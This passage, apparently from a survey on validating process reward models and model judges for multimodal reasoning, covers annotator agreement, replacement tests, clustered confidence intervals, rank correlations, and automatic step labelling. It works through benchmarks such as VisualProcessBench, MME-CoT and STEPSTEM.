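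The ceiling also depends on the instructions given to annotators. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three experts judge whether whole responses about images were correct. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told annotators to look for major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75%. When three yes-or-no verdicts are split, one of the three pairs still agrees, so these figures imply that pairwise agreement rose from 74% to 83%. A scorer that reported minor faults would agree less with the new labels than one that ignored such faults.

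The agreement a judge can be expected to reach with people can differ greatly between steps of the same task. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), two reviewers and a model judge graded 60 steps of reasoning about brain scans, divided into six kinds, on a five-point scale. The paper measures agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On the third kind of step, the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.94, but the judge's agreement with them was only 0.48 and 0.36, which suggests a real weakness in the judge. On the final synthesis, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, and the judge's agreement with them was higher, at 0.42 and 0.50. This suggests that people do not share a standard for grading that step. All of these figures are very uncertain because there were so few steps of each kind, but a single average would have hidden the difference between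 them.

Wang and colleagues' own PRM has a macro F1 of 62.0 on VisualProcessBench, which is clearly better than guessing. But without a figure for agreement between their annotators, we can't tell how close that is to the score a human annotator would get.

### Tests of whether a scorer can replace an annotator

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test of whether a model is good enough to replace a human annotator, which kappa and F1 scores do not establish. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

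The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the rest. Suppose three annotators label a step correct, correct and incorrect, and the model labels it correct. When the third annotator is left out, the model matches both of the others and the third matches neither, so the model does better. When the first is left out, the model and the first annotator each match one of the remaining two, and the tie counts for both. The test then computes the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model.

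A paired t-test then checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a tolerance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Because of the tolerance, a model can pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

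Accuracy alone does not determine whether a model passes. On a word-association task with sixteen categories, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed, because people agreed with each other on just a third of pairs. On a task comparing two conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but failed, beating none of the three experts even with a larger tolerance. That second dataset was small, which may explain part of the failure. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

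This test works properly only if all annotators label the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The allowed drop in alpha is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 - alpha). The model passes if at most 5% of the samples show a larger drop.

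Of 201 model-dataset pairs, 71 passed with the default prompt and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. The test is strict when people agree closely. On the image dataset Flickr8k, the human alpha was 0.87, which allows a loss of about 0.013, and the best model failed because it brought alpha down to 0.85. The margin becomes very wide when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model labelling at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

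Both tests measure how closely a scorer matches the judgments the annotators share, so neither can detect an error that most of them make. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority verdict gets the best possible score. If two out of three annotators wrongly reject the strip solution to the area problem, a scorer that correctly accepts it does worse than one that rejects it.

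Both tests need at least three human labels per item, so neither can be run on VisualProcessBench as published. A new round of labelling on about a hundred solutions would be enough to try them, provided the analysis accounts for several steps coming from the same solution.

### Steps from one solution are not independent

VisualProcessBench has 24,276 usable labels, but they carry less information than the same number of independent labels would. A scorer that misreads a figure may misjudge every later step that depends on it. One annotator's reading of the rules can affect the labels for a whole solution, and several models may have answered the same question about the same picture.

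By a standard approximation, the variance of the estimated agreement grows by a factor of 1 + (m - 1)r, where m is the number of steps in each solution and r is the correlation between the scorer's success on two steps of the same solution. For 100 solutions with nine steps each and a raw agreement of 64%, treating the 900 steps as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. If r is 0.3, an invented but plausible value, the factor is 3.4 and the interval widens to nearly ±6 points. Two scorers whose measured agreement differs by four points could then easily be equally good.

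A bootstrap avoids guessing r. It draws problems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps every solution and step from each drawn problem, and recomputes the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A comparison of two scorers should use the same draws for both and take the difference between their results on each draw, since some sets of problems are harder for every scorer.

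*Talked Out of the Truth* uses this method with 2,000 resamples of 200 items. One of its measures applies only to the 50 to 67 items that both labellers put in a particular category, and the paper treats those findings as exploratory because the intervals are wider. Step-level work should resample whole problems, because resampling single steps would break up the groups that cause the uncertainty.

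### Ranking across problems and within one problem

Many scorers produce a grade between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. One can turn the grades into verdicts with a threshold and compute kappa, or check whether the scorer ranks rationales in the same order as people do. Two rank correlations measure how closely the orders match, and both run from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Spearman's correlation looks at how far each rationale's position differs between the two rankings. With n rationales, no ties, and d as the difference in position for each rationale:

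Spearman = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² - 1))

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs:

Kendall = (same order - opposite order) / (n × (n - 1) / 2)

Suppose people rank four rationales 1, 2, 3, 4 and the scorer swaps the first two. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's rho is 1 - 12/60 = 0.8. Five pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67. Both measures depend only on order, so neither changes if the scorer's grades are all far too high.

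These correlations can mislead when researchers pool rationales from different problems. In the invented example below, people and a scorer each grade four rationales for a hard problem and four for an easy one.

| Problem | Grades from people | Grades from the scorer | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.22, 0.28, 0.20, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.82, 0.88, 0.80, 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
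| Both together | all eight | all eight | 0.76 | 0.57 |

Within each problem, the scorer's order is unrelated to the human one. It gives its highest score to the rationale that people ranked second from the bottom. But both the scorer and people grade every rationale for the easy problem above every rationale for the hard one, which is enough to produce a respectable pooled correlation. With a hundred such problems, each a little easier than the last and all ranked in the right order, the pooled Kendall correlation would be 0.99, even though the scorer's order within each problem would still be unrelated to the human one.

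Kappa has the same flaw. Suppose 90% of the steps are correct in an easy problem and 30% are correct in a hard problem with the same number of steps. A scorer that passes every step of the easy problem and rejects every step of the hard one agrees with 80% of the labels and has a kappa of 0.60, even though its kappa within each problem is 0.

Pooled agreement is useful for finding the questions on which a model reasons badly. Best-of-N selection and GRPO compare answers to the same question, so they depend on how those answers are ordered. For those uses, researchers should compute the correlation separately for each question and average the results. They have to leave out questions where all the rationales have the same human grade, because there is no order to recover, and it helps to report how many there were.

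### Blind labels and reviewed verdicts

All the statistics so far assume that people label steps without knowing what the scorer decided. A cheaper method is to show people the scorer's verdict and ask whether it is reasonable. The resulting percentages measure how often people accept a verdict, which is a looser test than whether they would have given the same one. If a step could fairly get either 0.5 or 1, two people grading it blind may well differ, yet each might accept the other's grade as reasonable. Reviewers may also accept a persuasive explanation that they would not have come up with themselves.

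*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the review method to check a judge of visual reasoning. The models being judged could generate instructions for editing the picture as they reasoned, such as highlighting an object or adding a line, and then continue from the edited image. The judge, GPT-5.4, picked one key step in each trajectory (the full record of reasoning and edits) and gave grades of 0, 0.5 or 1 on three questions. One question, render faithfulness, was whether the edited image matched the model's instructions.

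Two annotators then reviewed the judge's grades and explanations for 240 trajectories, rating each grade reasonable, partially reasonable or unreasonable. For render faithfulness, 70.2% of their 480 ratings were "reasonable" and 92.9% were at least "partially reasonable". The higher figure can include wrong grades, because the instructions allowed "partially reasonable" for a grade that was slightly too high or too low. On a three-value scale, even the smallest possible error is half the range.

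The two annotators behind the pooled 70.2% also differed widely. One called 83.8% of the render-faithfulness grades reasonable and the other 56.7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 27% of the trajectories. Yan and colleagues report no kappa for the two annotators, but agreement on whether a grade was fully reasonable was at most 73%, against 54.5% expected by chance, so kappa cannot have been higher than 0.40. When "partially reasonable" also counts as acceptance, the two rates are almost the same, at 93.3% and 92.5%. The annotators seem to have agreed on which grades were unreasonable, but not on which were fully reasonable.

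Yan and colleagues also limited the sample to trajectories where something had probably gone wrong, such as a poorly executed edit or a relevant edit followed by a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to look for the judge's weak points, but the percentages do not estimate how it performs on all 4,800 trajectories.

Loosening the definition of a match can raise blind agreement as well. In *MR-Align* (2025), two people independently gave each step of a model's reasoning one or two labels from a list of fifteen strategies. They chose exactly the same labels for 51% of steps. When the researchers also counted cases where one person's labels were a subset of the other's, agreement on the same set of labels rose to 83%. Both figures still reflect independent judgments. Comparable evidence for the See2Think judge would require people to score the same key steps as 0, 0.5 or 1 without seeing its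 grades. Researchers could then calculate a weighted kappa between the two annotators and another between each annotator and the judge.

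## How reference-free scorers compare with human labels

VisualProcessBench's annotators did not see any scorer's verdicts, so comparing a scorer with their labels is a blind test. Several teams have run this test on PRMs since 2025, and the best macro F1 has risen from 62 to 69. These PRMs were trained on automatic labels, which measure something different from what the annotators judged.

### True steps and rescuable steps

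Wang and colleagues trained VisualPRM on about two million steps from 400,000 solutions without labelling any by hand. They labelled a step "correct" if at least one of sixteen continuations from it reached the right answer. The labels therefore show whether the model could still reach the answer from that step, whereas a human annotator judges whether the step is true.

| Step in the area problem | Is it true? | Can a continuation still reach 20? |
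|---|---|---|
| "The figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle" | no | yes, because 5 × 4 happens to be 20 |
| "The figure is a complete 6 by 4 rectangle" | no | yes, if one continuation notices the missing corner |
| "The missing corner has an area of 4" | yes | yes, unless all sixteen continuations go wrong later |

Recovery, as in the second row, is probably more common than a coincidence like the one in the first. If each of the sixteen continuations has a 10% chance of correcting for the missing corner, the chance that at least one does is 1 - 0.9^16, or 81%.

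The rule can also reject correct steps. On a problem so hard that only 1% of continuations from a correct step reach the right answer, all sixteen fail 85% of the time, and the step is then labelled incorrect. It may also reject a correct step that follows from an earlier error. In the problem about arranging digits, the annotators marked 54 + 32 = 86 correct, but automatic labelling would probably mark it incorrect because most continuations would give 86 as the final answer, which is wrong.

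In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often automatic step labels match human ones, using 50 text-only problems and eight continuations per step. The labels matched on 78.2% of steps when a weak model wrote the continuations and on 83.4% when a strong one did. Correct steps outnumber errors in this set, so these percentages overstate how well the automatic labels distinguish the two.

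A strong model can also make the labels worse. In one *Athena* example, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution contains the false step 133 = 13 × 10. The weak model continues from there and gets a wrong answer. The strong model drops that step, factors 133 as 19 × 7 and correctly answers 205, so the false step counts as correct.

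### The 2025 results

On VisualProcessBench, VisualPRM did about as well as the proprietary models that Wang and colleagues prompted to judge steps. Random guessing scores 50.

| Scorer | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 62.3 |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 44.4 |

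Most of the open models scored near chance because they passed most steps, whether or not the steps were sound. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the exception. Size helped only a little, since InternVL2.5-78B scored less than five points higher than the 8B version despite having almost ten times as many parameters.

A macro F1 of 62 is still modest. A scorer could reach it by accepting about 64% of correct steps and rejecting about 64% of incorrect ones.

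VisualPRM's training labels may have made it lenient as well. Only about 10% of its training steps counted as incorrect, compared with 32% of the non-neutral steps in the benchmark. Its official code partly offsets this with a strict cut-off of 0.85 for passing a step.

### Filtering the training labels

To reduce errors in the labels, Wang, Liu and colleagues labelled each step twice, once with continuations from a weak model and once with continuations from a strong one, and kept only the steps on which the two labels agreed. In their check on 50 problems, the labels they kept matched the human ones 94.1% of the time. That figure excludes the disputed steps, which were probably the hardest to label.

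The researchers applied the filter to multimodal problems and trained Athena-PRM on about 5,000 solutions. They also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, which makes lucky guesses much rarer. Athena-PRM scored 65.9 on VisualProcessBench. This score is not due to the filter alone, because the researchers also started from a model already trained to judge final answers and repeated examples with faulty steps during training.

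In the area problem, the filter would remove the step "the figure is a complete 6 by 4 rectangle" if the strong model detected the missing corner and the other model did not, because their labels would then differ. But both models would reach 20 from "the figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle", so that false step would stay in the training data labeled as correct.

### Checking the visual facts separately

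Wang, Guan and colleagues begin *Grounding the Score* with a case in which VisualPRM rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that the figure did not have. Their method, explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), checks what a solution assumes about the image separately from its reasoning. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a solution and states, for each step, the visual fact on which the step depends, or "null" if there is none. These statements form a checklist.
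2. A second model, the constraint extractor, reads the image and the question once. It lists measurements, relations such as "parallel", and the way the parts of a figure fit together. Each of these constraints has a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A matching function gives each claim on the checklist a support value. A claimed measurement receives the confidence of the matching constraint if the two numbers differ by less than 15%, and 0 otherwise. A claim that the function cannot parse receives 0.5.
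4. The geometric mean of the support values is the solution's reliability, r. One unsupported claim is enough to bring r close to zero.
5. A PRM or model judge gives each step a reward between -1 and 1. If the step depends on the image, EVPV multiplies the reward by 1 / (1 + exp(-10 × (r - 0.5))), which is near 0 when r is low and near 1 when r is high.

Suppose the extractor outputs, with 0.95 confidence, that the whole rectangle is 6 wide and 4 high and the missing corner is 2 by 2. The misread solution's claim that the height is 4 is supported, but its claim that the width is 5 is not. Its r is about 0.001 and its multiplier is 0.007, so if the PRM wrongly gave it a reward of 0.8, EVPV would reduce that to about 0.005. The subtraction solution's claims are all supported, so its r is 0.95 and a reward of 0.8 would drop only to 0.79.

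The tolerance is loose for small whole numbers. If the policy had misread the width as 7 instead of 6, its claim would have passed, because the difference of 1 is less than 15% of 7 (1.05).

The two-strip solution could also lose its reward. If it claims that the top strip is 4 wide and the extractor lists only the whole rectangle and the corner, the claim has no match and its support is 0. This could well happen, because the extractor learned from a larger model that was given a correct solution to each training problem and listed the facts that mattered for solving it. EVPV needs no reference chain when it grades, but it may still give higher scores to solutions that follow the same routes as those used for training.

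The researchers' own EVPV-PRM scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench. Adding EVPV to general models acting as judges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 67.1 to 68.6, Qwen3-VL-235B's from 58.5 to 65.5, and GPT-4o-mini's by less than a point.

The extracted constraints, which the judges received in their prompts when EVPV was attached, are a likelier reason for these gains than the multiplier. The paper counts a step as correct whenever its reward is above zero, and the multiplier is always positive, so it can shrink a reward but cannot change whether the step counts as correct. Yet EVPV-PRM's score changed by up to 0.7 points when the researchers moved the multiplier's midpoint away from 0.5, which should be impossible under the published formula. The system they tested may therefore have differed slightly from the one they describe.

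Wang, Guan and colleagues randomly altered a growing share of the fields in the constraints and kept everything else the same. Macro F1 fell steadily for every judge they tested, although altering a small share did little harm. This is good evidence that the judges benefited from the accuracy of the constraints and not just from a longer prompt.

Other tests on EVPV-PRM support the same conclusion. It scored 62.1 with no constraints and 59.8 with the constraints shuffled, so wrong facts were worse than none. Surprisingly, dropping some constraints from the list lowered the score to 35.8, below that of a judge that passes every step. The researchers attribute this to incomplete evidence. The PRM may treat a fact missing from the list as false, which would also hurt the two-strip solution.

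The extractor makes mistakes even without deliberate corruption. In a human check of 534 problems, annotators found support in the image for 82% of the constraints, but for only 74% of those describing relations.

### Reasoning before judging

In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to write a short analysis of the whole solution before judging its steps one by one. They reused the VisualPRM training solutions but made the labels stricter. A step counted as correct only if at least 75% of its continuations succeeded, and as incorrect only if at most 12.5% did. They did not train on verdicts for steps between these thresholds.

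The stricter rule removes most of the cases where a wrong step is accepted because a few continuations happen to succeed. It still accepts "the figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle", because nearly every continuation from that step succeeds.

In the first stage of training, the model learned from 5,592 step labels, together with analyses written by Kimi-K2.6. In the second, it trained on 40,000 solutions with a method based on GRPO, in which most of the reward was the macro F1 of its verdicts within each solution. The starting model scored 42.5 on VisualProcessBench. It reached 66.8 after the first stage and 69.2 after the second, according to a 2026 revision of the paper. Without the written analysis, the final model scored 65.5.

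Chen and colleagues credit the second-stage improvement to reinforcement learning, because ordinary supervised training on the same pool of solutions lowered the score to 61.2. The comparison is not quite fair, since the supervised version trained on examples without written analyses and may have lost some of its ability to reason before judging.

Some of VRPRM's lead over VisualPRM may also come from training on a more representative share of incorrect steps. In its second training stage, 32% of the labels were "incorrect", almost exactly the share in VisualProcessBench. A scorer trained on that share is less likely to need a special cut-off than one trained on 10% incorrect labels.

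### Whether the scores can be compared

The papers describe their overall scores in conflicting terms. *VRPRM* pools the steps from all five source benchmarks before computing macro F1. *Grounding the Score* describes an average across the benchmarks, and *Athena* calls its overall result both "micro-F1" and "macro F1". But in each paper, the average of the five benchmark results, weighted by number of solutions, is within about half a point of the overall score, so all the papers seem to give larger benchmarks more weight.

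That choice affects the ranking. The third column below gives each of the five benchmarks equal weight.

| PRM | Reported overall score | Equal weight for each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| Athena-PRM | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| EVPV-PRM | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| VRPRM | 69.2 | 68.2 |

VRPRM has the highest reported score, but Athena-PRM is slightly ahead when the benchmarks count equally. Athena-PRM did very well on the three smallest benchmarks, scoring 74.1 on MMMU against VRPRM's 60.1. On MathVerse and MathVision, which supply most of the solutions, it scored slightly below VisualPRM. A clear gap separates VisualPRM from the three later PRMs, but the order of those three depends on which problems one cares about.

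Prompts and other test settings can change scores as much as the choice of method does. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.9 when Wang and colleagues tested it and 53.6 when Wang, Guan and colleagues did. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 and 57.2 in the same two tests. Telling EVPV-PRM to judge leniently lowered its score by 2.3 points, and hiding the earlier steps lowered it by 4.0. None of the variations in *Grounding the Score* beat the reported configuration, which could mean that the researchers chose their settings on the benchmark itself. If so, the reported 67.5 is slightly too high.

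Sampling error adds a smaller uncertainty. If verdicts within a solution correlate at 0.3, as in the earlier example, a raw agreement of 70% on the whole benchmark has a 95% interval of about ±1 point. VRPRM's 1.7-point lead over EVPV-PRM is therefore suggestive, but a bootstrap comparing both PRMs on the same problems would be better evidence.

Even two scorers with the same macro F1 can behave differently. These invented examples use VisualProcessBench's proportions of correct and incorrect steps.

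| | Correct steps rejected | Incorrect steps rejected | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scorer | 29% | 71% | 69 |
| Cautious scorer | 15% | 52% | 69 |

The strict scorer finds more errors but rejects almost twice as many correct steps. Nearly half of the steps it rejects are correct. If researchers publish only the macro F1, readers can't tell whether a scorer is strict or lenient.

### Which errors scorers miss

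The best way to measure how well a scorer detects one type of error, such as misreadings, is to compute the share of steps with that error that it rejects. Precision does not work for individual error types, because a correct step that the scorer wrongly rejects has no error type. Researchers also need to report how many correct steps the scorer rejects, since a scorer that rejects every step would catch every error.

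On VisualProcessBench, the indirect evidence points to misreadings. They were the most common cause of incorrect steps in the classification by Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier, and most judges improved when given facts extracted from the image. Without the image, EVPV-PRM scored 54.9 with the extracted facts and 48.2, no better than guessing, without them. A good text-only judge should score higher than that because some calculation errors are visible in the text alone, but EVPV-PRM was trained with images, so removing them may have hurt its performance.

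Misreadings are therefore probably the most common type of missed error on this benchmark. This does not show that scorers miss a larger *share* of misreadings than of faulty deductions. A scorer that caught half of each would still miss more misreadings, because there are more of them.

ProJudgeBench has a different mix of errors, with reasoning errors the most common. When Ai and colleagues tested eleven models as judges on it, the proprietary models did much better than the open ones. They narrowed the gap by training open models on ProJudge-173k. During training, the models sometimes judged a solution directly and sometimes solved the problem themselves first. Solving it first gives a judge something to check the steps against, but the judge might then distrust a valid solution that uses a different method.

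### Weak scorers or unsuitable labels

A scorer can agree only modestly with human labels because it judges steps badly, because the labels are wrong, or because the labels follow a different definition of a correct step.

For most of the open models tested in 2025, the disagreement with human labels was clearly due to scorer error. These models marked nearly every step correct, which no reasonable definition of a correct step would justify on a benchmark where almost a third of the relevant steps are incorrect. The labels didn't limit VisualPRM to its score of 62 either, since later PRMs scored 66 to 69 on the same labels.

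Random labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain why scores stop around 69. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect scorer would still get a macro F1 of about 88. Its score would fall to 69 only if about 22% were wrong, and the reviews of finished labels would almost certainly have exposed that many errors.

A difference in how scorers and annotators define an incorrect step is harder to rule out. In the area example, the stricter judge matched every label when inherited errors counted, but its macro F1 is 68 if people judge each step on its own. That example is invented, but Chen and colleagues did tell their model during training to reject steps that depend on an uncorrected error, while the VisualProcessBench annotators accepted at least some of them.

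The choice of training labels also affects the score. Wang and colleagues trained another version of their PRM on whether each step raised or lowered the share of successful continuations, and it scored only 55.0. They attribute this to noise, which is plausible because the difference between two noisy estimates is even noisier. But these labels also measure improvement, whereas annotators judge correctness, so the two differ on a correct step that leaves the chance of success unchanged.

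For its first training set, *VRPRM* accepted Kimi-K2.6's analysis of a solution only if it matched every confident automatic label. It accepted 83% of the solutions whose steps were all labeled "correct", but only 47% of those with at least one "incorrect" label. Kimi may have been wrong, and some of its responses failed because of their format. Still, the automatic labels seem less dependable in the solutions with "incorrect" labels, which are meant to train a PRM to recognize errors. Chen and colleagues leave a manual audit of their training labels to future work.

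Researchers could separate the explanations with existing data, for example by scoring only the steps up to and including the first error in each solution. Inherited errors come later, so if a scorer does much better on this subset, the definition is probably causing some of the disagreement with human labels. If it still misses the first errors, it is a weak scorer. The proportion of errors is different in this subset, so the comparison should include the rates at which the scorer rejects correct and incorrect steps, as well as macro F1.

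A more direct test would have experts judge a few hundred steps on which the scorer and the annotators disagree, without telling them which verdict was whose. The experts would need the image, a written rule for errors inherited from earlier steps, and the option to answer that the verdict depends on that rule. Their judgments would show whether the disagreements came mostly from mistakes by the scorer or from mistakes in the labels. They should also judge some steps on which the scorer and the annotators agreed, because both may have accepted the same misreading.

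## How reference-based scorers are validated

VisualProcessBench tests whether a scorer can distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Researchers who build reference-based scorers have tended to compare them with human judgments of other things, such as how much of the reference a solution covers, and some report no human check at all. A scorer can agree closely with people about coverage and still give low scores to sound solutions.

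### Recall and precision in MME-CoT

Jiang and colleagues prepared references for the 837 reasoning questions in their benchmark. GPT-4o first drafted a solution from the question and the correct answer. Annotators then reduced the draft to the key steps needed to reach the answer, or wrote their own solution if the draft was unusable. Questions have an average of 3.2 key conclusions and 1.4 key statements about the picture.

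GPT-4o then grades each rationale twice. The first time, it looks for the key steps:

recall for one method = key steps found in the rationale / key steps listed for that method

When the annotators listed several methods, the rationale's score is its highest recall across them. Under the prompt, a key step counts only if the rationale states or directly entails it, with the same values.

The second time, GPT-4o divides the rationale into steps and sets aside background information, such as a restatement of the question. It grades the rest, which are statements about the picture and logical inferences:

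precision = correct graded steps / all graded steps

A step that matches the reference is correct. A step that isn't in the reference is also correct if its logic is valid and it contradicts neither the reference nor the answer. The final grade is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Jiang and colleagues use references partly because a judge may be unable to solve the problem it is grading, and their judge, GPT-4o, answered only 40.6% of the reasoning questions correctly. But some grading is easier than solving. A judge can reject 5 × 4 = 25 even if it can't find the area of the figure. A reference also gives little help with steps that it neither contains nor contradicts. If the reference doesn't include a bottom strip, GPT-4o has to judge without its help whether that strip's area is 12, which is the ability Jiang and colleagues doubt.

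In one of the paper's examples, the question asks which of two dishes is healthier, and the reference describes the second dish as roasted chicken. QVQ-72B-Preview called it a plate of roasted potatoes, yet GPT-4o counted all five graded steps as correct, including that one. Either the reference is wrong or GPT-4o accepted a misreading. People could check how often this happens, but the February 2025 version of the paper reports no human check of GPT-4o's verdicts.

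### The area problem with one reference and with two

Suppose the annotators list only the subtraction method, with the key steps 6 × 4 = 24, 2 × 2 = 4 and 24 - 4 = 20. A judge that follows the prompts would find only the last of these, the answer, in the strip solution. It would still count all three strip steps as correct, because 12 and 8 are sound and don't contradict the reference. In the misread solution, only the final answer would pass. The multiplication 5 × 4 = 20 would fail because it uses a width that contradicts the reference.

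| Solution | Precision | Recall, one reference | F1, one reference | Recall, two references | F1, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole minus corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two strips | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Misread as 5 by 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

Plain result matching scores the misread solution above the strip solution, 0.50 to 0.33. Accepting sound steps that are not in the reference corrects that order, but with one reference the strip solution still gets half the grade of the subtraction solution. Adding a second reference makes those two grades equal without raising the misread solution's grade.

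The precision values depend on the judge being competent. If GPT-4o rejected 12 and 8 because it could not find support for them, the strip solution's precision would fall to 1/3, and its F1 with one reference would be 0.33, the same as the misread solution's.

Every model that Jiang and colleagues tested had much lower recall than precision. GPT-4o, for example, scored 51.2 on recall and 85.4 on precision. QVQ-72B and Virgo-72B answered slightly more reasoning questions correctly than GPT-4o but had slightly lower recall, and Jiang and colleagues infer that such models sometimes skip intermediate steps. A model that took a route the reference doesn't list would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the scores which happened.

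### Matching text and pictures in order

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces STEPSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems in science and engineering. The reference solutions mix text with pictures because some models can now draw as they reason. About a quarter of the problems have more than one reference solution.

The scorer compares two text steps using the attention weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which determine how much the model draws on each word when it processes another. For each word in the reference step, the scorer finds the strongest link to a word in the rationale step, then averages these links to get the similarity of the two steps. It then pairs reference steps with rationale steps to make the best overall match while keeping both sets of steps in order. Some steps may go unpaired. The text score is the average similarity of the pairs.

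For pictures, experts drew boxes around the important regions of each reference image. An image-recognition network compares these regions with patches of the pictures that the model generated, and each reference image takes its best match, in any order. A model could exploit this by drawing one generic picture that resembles everything, so the scorer applies a penalty:

picture score = average best match × (1 - 0.2 × (1 - D))

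D is the number of different generated pictures among the best matches, divided by the number of reference pictures. If one generated picture is the best match for all three reference pictures, D is 1/3 and the score drops by 13%.

The scorer combines the text and picture scores into a local score, weighting each by the number of steps of that kind in the reference. Qwen3.5-9B also checks the whole rationale for each key point of the reference, and the global score is the share it finds. The process score is the square root of (local² + global²) / 2. The scorer computes this score for every reference and keeps the highest.

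The ban on crossing pairs can lower a sound solution's score. Suppose the reference reaches its results in the order 24, 4, 20. A solution that works out the missing corner first will have 4, 24, 20, and only two of those three results can be paired with their counterparts.

The global score partly makes up for this. The judge is prompted to grade generously and may count an unwritten text step if the final result clearly implies it. This protects solutions that compress or rearrange the reference, but it also favours solutions with right answers. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* treats the higher scores of correctly answered problems as evidence that the score captures reasoning quality, but the prompt may account for some of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's text coverage was 87 when its answer was right and 62 when it was wrong. Its similarity score for text steps, which is computed without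 that instruction, differed less, at 71 and 64.

The process score also depends heavily on whether a model generates images. Gemini 3.1 Pro produces only text, so it got zero for every picture in the references. It answered 38% of the 269 questions with text answers correctly and had a process score of 38.1. Janus-Pro, which can generate images, answered one of those questions correctly and had a process score of 41.0. The process score makes more sense as a measure of how much of an illustrated reference each model reproduced than as a ranking of how well the two models reason.

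### What the experts were asked

STEPSTEM validated its process score on 80 solutions, one from each of four models for each of 20 problems. Three experts independently compared each solution with the reference and found the longest opening stretch of reference steps that the solution covered correctly and in order. A solution that covered the first three of six reference steps scored 3/6 = 0.5. When a problem had several references, the experts' score was the highest across them, as in the automatic method.

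*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* plots the experts' scores beside the automatic ones and reports "good qualitative agreement" in the main text and "strong qualitative agreement" in the appendix. It gives no correlation or average error for this comparison. It says the experts' scores varied moderately but gives no coefficient for agreement between the experts. A correlation for one model would be imprecise anyway, because with 20 problems a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.87.

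In the plots, the automatic scores rise and fall with the experts' scores from problem to problem, but differences in problem difficulty alone could produce that pattern. The experts graded four solutions to each problem, so the researchers could also check whether the scorer ranks those four in the same order as the experts do.

### Coverage and correctness

The experts judged how closely a solution followed the reference, so their scores cannot show whether an unmatched step was wrong. Better numbers would not fix this larger problem. The table applies the experts' method to the area problem, with subtraction as the only reference, and adds the share of steps that annotators would mark correct if inherited errors count as errors.

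| Solution | Scorer's recall | Experts: opening stretch covered | Annotators: share of steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole minus corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two strips | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Misread as 5 by 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The scorer's recall has a correlation of 1 with the experts' coverage scores and 0.5 with the annotators' correctness scores. Both groups are right, since the strip solution never calculates the area of the whole rectangle but its steps are sound. If researchers reported only the first correlation, a reader might think the scorer is excellent at evaluating reasoning, even though it gives the strip solution and the misreading the same score.

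High agreement about coverage is still useful because it shows that the scorer recognises reference steps in different wording and doesn't mark missing steps as present. Concluding that unmatched steps are wrong also requires assuming that the references include every valid line of reasoning.

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* acknowledges that a single reference can unfairly penalise valid solutions. In one example, the task is to find the angular momentum of two rotating masses. The solution from GPT-5.4, working with an image generator, was closest to a reference that calculates each mass's contribution directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solution was closest to one that uses the inertia tensor, which describes how mass is distributed around an axis. Both answers were right, and the solutions scored 0.65 and 0.70 against their closest references. With only one of those references, at least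 one of the solutions would have scored lower.

Adding references helps, but the human check cannot show which ones are missing, because the experts and the scorer use the same list of references.

### A judge that works only from text

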